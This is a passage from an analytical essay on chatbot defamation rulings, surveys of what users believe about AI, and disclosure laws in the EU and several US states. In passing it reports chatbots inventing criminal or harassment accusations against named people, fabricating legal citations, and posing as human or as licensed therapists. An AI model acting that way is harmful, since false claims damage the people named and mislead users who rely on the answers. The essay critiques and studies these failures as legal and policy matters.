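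The complaint also relies on the chatbot's statements about itself. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI on this point while claiming that it constantly lied about him. Adams replied that it was at least possible the AI tracked its users and had counted correctly. She also would not rule out that it "can review and understand its own programming and design" and had accurately reported what it found.

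These possibilities are very remote. A model's weights hold no record of what it has told other people, so it could give the right number only if Google's software had identified the false answers, counted the people who saw them, and put the total in the model's input. Without that information, a model asked for the number may well make one up, and seven exact digits make it look like a real count. Claude's mistaken account of how it added two numbers is also a good reason to distrust a chatbot's description of its own design.

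Adams was following the rules for early rulings and did not find that the chatbot had told the truth. She wrote that the court could reconsider the admission once the parties had exchanged evidence, and Google's logs should show whether any such count exists. Still, the passage illustrates the risk that the theory that a chatbot knows itself as a person does can help a lawsuit survive an early ruling. This can happen in a legal system where claimants need only show what is possible and judges consider a chatbot's abilities not yet "universally understood".

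*Walters* passed that hurdle too, but later failed. Unlike Walters, Starbuck can argue that he told Google about the problem before any of the 22 statements appeared. He had complained publicly on X since 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. But he must prove actual malice by people at Google, and a chatbot's statements won't be enough to prove it.

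### The imagined user and the surveyed one

The four decisions rest on different pictures of the user, partly because the judges were answering different questions at different stages.

| Case | The user the decision maker had in mind | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | A journalist who had seen ChatGPT invent things and would check | Repeated, and counted against belief |
| *Moffatt* | A customer who expects an airline's website to be right throughout | The decision mentions none |
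| Munich | An average user who reads the summary and has no reason to go further | None in the summary itself |
| *Starbuck* | Not yet decided | Left until there is evidence |

Surveys partly support the first and third pictures. Most American adults know that AI can get facts wrong, so the general caution of the reader in the Georgia case is common. But that reader also checks, while only a minority of people who see AI answers in search results say they often click the links. The Munich judges described that behaviour well, but their conclusion that users have no reason to check is weaker, because most people know that errors occur.

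A person may know that chatbots are sometimes wrong and still believe the answer in front of her, because nothing about it looks wrong. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they had been told to judge each answer. A court that infers that users would not believe a particular statement because they know chatbots make mistakes overlooks this difficulty.

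There is less evidence about whom users see as the speaker. A summary on Google's own search page is clearly Google's, but some people left Google out of their drawings of Gemini, which suggests that average users aren't always as sure who is behind an answer as the decisions assume. The Munich judges relied mainly on features of the text, which would support the same result even if half the users had never thought about who wrote it.

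Lawyers could test such assumptions with surveys, which they often commission in American trademark and advertising disputes to find out what consumers understand. In a defamation case, a survey could show people the disputed answer with the warnings that users saw, and ask whether they thought the person had done what the answer described. None of the decisions in *Moffatt*, Munich and *Starbuck* cites evidence of this kind.

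### Warned, but still worse off

Simple arithmetic suggests that a clear warning usually can't reduce belief in a chatbot's statement to a harmless level. This weakens companies' argument that such a warning makes it unreasonable to believe a chatbot without checking.

Suppose an employer thinks that 95% of a chatbot's factual answers are right. She reads a warning about mistakes and takes it so seriously that she lowers the figure to 80%. The chatbot then tells her that a job applicant has a conviction for theft. If she applies her general figure, she still thinks the conviction is four times as likely to be real as invented. Suppose also that hiring a thief would cost her 20 times as much as turning away an honest applicant. She should reject the applicant whenever

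$$20p > 1 - p$$

where *p* is the chance that the accusation is true. That is the case for any *p* above 1/21, or about 5%. To protect the applicant, the warning would have to persuade her that at least 95% of such accusations are false. She could phone the applicant or look for court records, but if she has other candidates she may not bother.

So a warning can be honest, and a reader can believe it, without preventing the harm that defamation law is meant to remedy. The employer's general figure may be the wrong one to use, since models are more likely to invent details about people when they have little information beyond a name. But she wouldn't learn that from a standard warning. Riehl's disbelief was reasonable because he knew that this particular answer was suspect.

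The argument also becomes weaker as chatbots improve. Inforrm, a British blog on media law, suggests that the assumption in *Walters* will be harder to sustain as people come to trust AI and use it in their work. A false accusation is more believable from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time than from one that is often wrong. Better models should therefore falsely accuse fewer people, but those people should have stronger cases.

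The opposing argument is that a company can't promote a product as a source of answers and then disown the answers. The Munich judges came close to saying this when they observed that Google's defence undercut its own feature, and Rivers's refusal to make customers double-check a website rests on a similar idea. The argument has force against an unqualified answer at the top of a search page, but less against a company that sells a tool for drafting and research and tells users to verify important facts. This is because a tool, like a well-informed friend, can be very useful and still be a poor authority on whether a named person is a criminal.

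Neither argument addresses Cason's concern that a company couldn't operate a product like ChatGPT at all if it had to pay for every false statement, however careful it was. Google made a similar claim about AI in search to the Munich judges, who replied that the company had produced nothing to support it. They also thought that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it drew on. That would probably have caught this error, since none of those pages contained the overview's central claim.

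Courts could avoid much of the guesswork about users by holding a company liable if it kept producing a false statement after the victim had pointed it out. They would then ask what the company knew, which leaves records, instead of what an imaginary reader believes. The Munich judges considered limiting Google's duty to check to cases where it had been notified, but decided that this would make no difference because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form. Starbuck's letters may turn out to be the strongest part of his case, while Walters never asked for a retraction. A notice rule would be difficult to apply because a model can produce the same falsehood in new words, and a company can't simply delete it as it would a web page.

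### When the company makes the claim

Deceptive-marketing law covers companies' claims about their chatbots rather than the chatbots' output. In September 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", of deceiving customers. According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and employed no lawyers to assess it. DoNotPay settled by agreeing to pay $193,000, inform past subscribers of the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed like a professional. The FTC made the order final in early 2025.

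In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, hardly better than chance. Workado also agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

The FTC has to show that an advertising claim was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, but it doesn't have to find a customer who believed the claim and lost money. Its 1983 policy statement on deception is stricter on companies than the Georgia ruling in two ways. Fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, and a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. A court that imagines a single reasonable reader might disregard everyone who holds the database theory because it thinks a sensible person would know better. If an advertisement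 encouraged that belief, the 45% who hold it would be far more than a significant minority, though the FTC would still have to show that the belief was a reasonable reading of the advertisement and affected what people bought.

DoNotPay and Workado made claims specific enough for the FTC to check whether evidence supported them. Vague praise is safer for companies, because regulators assume that reasonable consumers don't take boasts such as "the smartest assistant ever" literally. The legal risk of advertising an accurate test score falls between the two. An advertisement for GPT-6.2 Astra that gave its 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the adapter would be true, but the FTC's definition of deception includes misleading omissions. To object, the agency would have to show what ordinary buyers take "100%" to mean and that knowing about the adapter would have changed their decision.

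## Do disclaimers, labels and disclosure rules correct what people believe?

After something has gone wrong, courts ask what the user should have believed, but lawmakers have tried to change users' beliefs beforehand by requiring companies to disclose information. Their rules aim at four different beliefs, and a message that corrects one may not change the others.

| Disclosure | Belief it should correct | What it assumes about people | What it leaves out |
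|---|---|---|---|
| Identity notice ("this is an AI") | I am talking to a person | They take human-like replies as a sign of a human | Whether the reply is right |
| Accuracy warning ("may make mistakes") | Its answers are reliable | They picture a store of checked facts | Which replies are doubtful |
| Label on text or images | A person made this | They assume that convincing content comes from people | Whether the content is true |
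| Developer's safety plan | Somebody has made sure this is safe | They expect AI to be tested before sale, like a medicine | Whether the precautions work |

None of the rules below requires a company to tell users how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

### Telling people it is a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception as applying only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't. The Commission points out that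 people can know chatbots exist without recognising one. Similarly, someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes can still fail to notice one.

The guidelines also cover the wording. "You are interacting with an AI system" is clear enough, but calling the product an "assistant" is too vague, and a sentence in the terms and conditions doesn't count. "This system uses LLMs" isn't enough on its own, because it names the technology without explaining what that means for the user. The EU is therefore not asking companies to teach users the engineers' explanation of how a chatbot works.

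Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities enforce most of the duties. The Commission's AI Office enforces them when one company makes both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

California takes the opposite default. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, so an app that calls itself an AI companion on its opening screen probably doesn't have to give them any further notice. An earlier draft, summarised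 in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), would have required a notice before any interaction and again every three hours.

The final law kept the three-hour reminder for users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. The rule covers "continuing" interactions, but the law doesn't define when one ends and the next begins, so a teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening might never see a reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

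Other states have followed. New York has required regular notices from companion chatbots since November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in March 2026, both effective on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). These two laws also cover design that keeps users engaged (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

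Some newer laws forbid the misleading behaviour itself. A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human to children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A court case under the law could end with the chatbot being shut down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. In one experiment, young people mostly blamed the company for this tactic. A ban has an advantage over a notice here because it removes the false claim. With only a notice, a chatbot can claim to be a nurse called Anna below a banner that identifies it as AI, and the user has to decide which to believe.

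### Does knowing it is a machine make people careful?

The Commission intends the identity notice to protect people from impersonation and fraud, and to help them avoid overreliance by adjusting their trust to the fact that they are dealing with AI. The notice suits the first purpose well. If someone wrongly thinks a bank employee is reading her complaint, one sentence can correct that belief.

The second job depends on people trusting a machine less than a person, and on factual questions they may trust it more. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, participants who never saw real scores expected much more of an AI partner than of an equally accurate human one. If chatbot users think the same way, telling them that the adviser is an AI could make them rely on it more. The experiment took place in January 2023, and the difference may have shrunk as people have seen many more chatbot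 mistakes. Still, it shows that the word "AI" doesn't automatically make people cautious.

Where misleading someone would be especially harmful, such as in health, legal and financial advice, the Commission asks for repeated notices that the adviser is a machine. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose probably knows that already, and needs to know whether the answer about this dose is uncertain.

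### Can a reminder do harm?

Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may backfire. Most people already rate a chatbot's feelings close to zero, and some users of companion apps treat the friendship as a kind of pretence. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will listen may already know what it is. In that case, a reminder gives her no new information and draws her attention to the lack of a human listener, perhaps while she is describing her loneliness. It might also lead her to confide more, if she likes talking to a machine because it can't judge her.

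One argument for reminders is that some users probably believe, or half believe, that their companion is real, and a reminder might help them. Another is that people are entitled to an honest answer about what they are talking to, whether or not it improves their mood or judgement. Children are a separate case because they may be less sure than adults of what a chatbot is.

Reminders that a chatbot is a machine are likely to have only a small effect on most adults, in either direction. People who watched Chen and colleagues' video presenting language models as machines rated a model's mental capacities no lower than people who watched no video, and a one-line notice is unlikely to do more. But those viewers had no attachment to the model, so we can infer little from this result about lonely users. To learn how reminders affect them, researchers would have to randomly vary the reminders that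 regular users of companion apps see, and measure their loneliness and contact with other people.

The timing of a reminder probably matters more than whether there is one at all. California's reminder appears at fixed intervals, so it can come in the middle of a crisis. The Commission requires some notices whenever a user asks what the system is or seems confused about it, which is when the information is new. California's law also requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, which gives them a person to turn to.

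The Commission raises a simpler problem, which it calls "banner blindness". People stop noticing a message they see all the time, so if a company constantly reminds every user, even the few who need the reminder may miss it.

### "May be inaccurate"

The New York State Senate's *A3411* (2025) would have required every generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its outputs may be inaccurate. The bill passed the legislature on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November.

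*NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the bill's two sponsors acted after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Hochul objected that it would also cover artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. Her objection has some merit, since it makes little sense to warn readers that a short story may be inaccurate.

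The bill would probably have changed few beliefs even if she had signed it. Every major chatbot already carries a warning, and about two-thirds of adults accept that AI can get facts wrong, so at most about a third could have learned something new from the notice. It would also have appeared above both true and false statements about the lawmakers, so readers couldn't have used it to tell which were false.

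Experiments on general cautions have been discouraging. When the German researchers at TRR 318 urged people to be sceptical of an AI's advice, their performance tended to get worse. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limitations rejected more of its right answers without clearly accepting fewer wrong ones. Their figures make it possible to estimate when such a text would be worthwhile. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. A student handles an answer well by accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong, so the shares handled well are

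$$\text{short text: } 0.81a + 0.44(1-a) \qquad \text{cautionary text: } 0.63a + 0.51(1-a)$$

Readers of the cautionary text would handle more answers well than readers of the short text only if the chatbot were right less than 28% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, readers of the short text would handle 77% of answers well and readers of the cautionary text 62%. At that accuracy, the cautionary text would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 23 times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

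These are rough figures from 36 students, and they assume that students would accept answers at the same rates whatever the chatbot's accuracy. The text also included tips on using ChatGPT, so it was more than a warning. Even so, the calculation shows why a general caution becomes harder to justify as chatbots improve. It discourages people from accepting right answers as well as wrong ones, and a growing share of the answers are right.

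### Marking the doubtful answers

A chatbot could instead mark its least certain answers. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. Assume that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. With only a standing warning, the user has to pick answers at random and will find two errors on average. If the chatbot marks its 20 least certain answers and seven of the errors are among them, the user will find seven by checking those.

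Current models could probably do this. The marks in the example catch 70% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag about 14% of the right ones, which gives a discrimination score of (1 + 0.70 − 0.14) / 2 = 0.78. Models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. The chatbot would only have to rank doubtful answers below safe ones. It wouldn't have to estimate its exact error rate, which models often misjudge.

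The evidence on readers is also more encouraging. In Steyvers and colleagues' data, people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, although their own answers didn't become more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. However, marking some answers could lead users to read the 80 unmarked ones less carefully, and three of those would still be wrong.

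*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* suggests that the important decision about a health question is whether to ask a chatbot at all. If so, a warning under the reply or a mark beside it appears too late to affect that decision.

### What an AI label means

Article 50 has two rules for AI-generated content. Companies that supply generators must mark the output in a way that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Organisations that use the generators must visibly label deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest.

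The text rule has a large exception. The Commission explains that a publisher doesn't have to label such text if somebody takes legal responsibility for it and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it. Spell-checking isn't enough. A newspaper may therefore print an article written entirely by a chatbot, without a label, if an editor has properly checked it. People who share AI content for non-professional reasons don't have to label it either.

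So the rule doesn't guarantee that a person wrote an unlabelled article. When the rule does require a label, the text didn't go through the review that would have exempted it, which is a better reason for caution than the fact that a machine wrote it. But readers can't assume that a labelled article wasn't reviewed, because a careful publisher may choose to label reviewed articles too.

How safely readers can assume that an unlabelled text was written by a person also depends on how many writers follow the labelling rules. If chatbots wrote 40 of 100 articles and writers labelled 36 of those, a reader who assumed the unlabelled ones were human-written would be wrong about 4 of 64, or 6%. If writers labelled only four, she would be wrong about 36 of 96, or 38%, close to the 40% she would get wrong with no labels at all.

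Academic publishing looks more like the second case. Lin describes an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. AI-assisted writing kept rising, explicit disclosure stayed rare, and the rate of AI-assisted writing didn't detectably differ between journals with and without a policy. The policies may have had other benefits that the analysis, as Lin reports it, didn't measure, such as making authors check citations. But the lack of a disclosure in such a journal is poor evidence that an article's authors worked without AI.

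### Teaching instead of telling

The EU's AI Act also has a rule meant to improve what people know about AI, but it applies to companies' staff and has never required chatbot companies to teach their customers anything. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller businesses as a reason.

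Schools and employers that want to teach people about AI have plenty of advice. *Generative AI Literacy* (Zhang and Magerko, 2025) reviews 100 publications and guides and condenses them into 12 guidelines. Under one of them, learners first decide whether a task suits AI at all. It cites a UNESCO flow chart that rates ChatGPT unsafe if the output must be correct and the user can't check it. This rule is useful because users know their own situation and don't need to understand how the chatbot works to apply it.

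Other guidelines are closer to folk theories. One is that generative AI has only a short-term memory, so users have to repeat information. This is true of the model's input, but a product may keep notes about a user and feed them back to the model. Someone who learned the guideline might share something private with a chatbot, believing the chatbot would soon forget it. Another guideline for learners is to treat outputs with caution and scepticism, the general advice that made the Estonian students reject right answers.

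The French workshop taught pupils to judge particular prompts, and its results look better on the same kind of calculation. Workshop pupils accepted faulty prompts 15 percentage points less often than the other pupils, and good ones 5 points less often. If *g* is the share of prompts that are good, the workshop pupils make the better choices overall whenever

$$0.15\,(1-g) > 0.05\,g$$

That holds as long as fewer than 75% of the prompts are good. For the Estonian text, the limit is 28% right answers. The two experiments measured different decisions, and the French one didn't assign pupils at random, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the idea that practice in spotting faults helps more than being told they exist.

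Changing how people work with AI may help even without teaching them about it. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors using ordinary resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. That gain of 7 to 10 points was smaller than GPT-4's lead in the first trial, so some doctors were probably still rejecting correct answers from the AI.

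### Safety plans for the public

Laws on developers' safety plans concern a different belief, that somebody has checked the most powerful AI systems. In December 2025, New York became the second state, after California, to regulate such systems. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that from January 2027 developers must have safety plans and alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours.

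Safety plans are poorly suited to correcting what the public believes about chatbots. They describe what a company intends to do about dangers such as cyberattacks, which doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a chatbot's tax advice. A reader might also take a plan as proof that the system is safe. Few Americans seem reassured so far, since 68% think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

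Such plans are more useful to regulators and journalists, who can compare what a company promised with what it did. An outside audit makes that easier because an auditor can report facts that contradict the company's account, which the company's own plan is unlikely to include. According to Levy, a California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

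### Folk theories inside the rules

People who write rules about AI have their own theories of how it works, and these can end up in the rules. Lin examined the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), and matched their wording to his four distinctions.

| Clause | Distinction it blurs | What Lin would ask instead |
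|---|---|---|
| APS: AI text can be "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | A model's training and the finished product | How did the author produce the text, and check it against primary sources? |
| SAGE: some models "might only have been trained on data up to a specific year" | A model's general abilities and one answer; training and product | Does this system search for current information, and who verifies it? |
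| APA: the company running the AI "will likely have access to" what users enter | Weights, current input and stored records | Where does this product keep the data, and who can see it? |
| SAGE and APS: AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | Competence and agency | Which tasks does the author mean, and how reliable is the system at them? |

The last clause is the clearest example, because it justifies a rule about manuscripts with a sweeping claim about minds that the rule doesn't need. A journal that wants authors to take responsibility could require them to be able to explain and defend every argument in the paper, including those an AI suggested. That requirement would remain reasonable whatever AI turned out to be capable of. The original claim is already hard to defend, since Lin also describes FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator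 and has discovered new mathematical constructions.

Lin criticizes the other clauses too harshly. The APS wrote, correctly, that models *can* produce implausible science, and SAGE wrote only that *some* models *might* lack recent information. The APA's "likely" is also fair for an ordinary commercial chatbot, although it would mislead a researcher who runs a model on her own computer and could safely use it for confidential data. These clauses mostly fail because they are vague. An author who reads that a model's knowledge may be out of date could conclude that turning on web search solves the problem, and stop checking.

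The same fault appears in court orders. After lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* cited decisions that an AI had invented, judges began requiring lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin notes that some of these orders cover "AI use" in general, although the danger was fabricated sources. Under such an order, a lawyer who used AI to correct her grammar might have to disclose it, while one who copied a false citation from a colleague's AI-written memo might think she had nothing to report. An order to read every cited case would cover both lawyers, and they could follow it without understanding chatbots.
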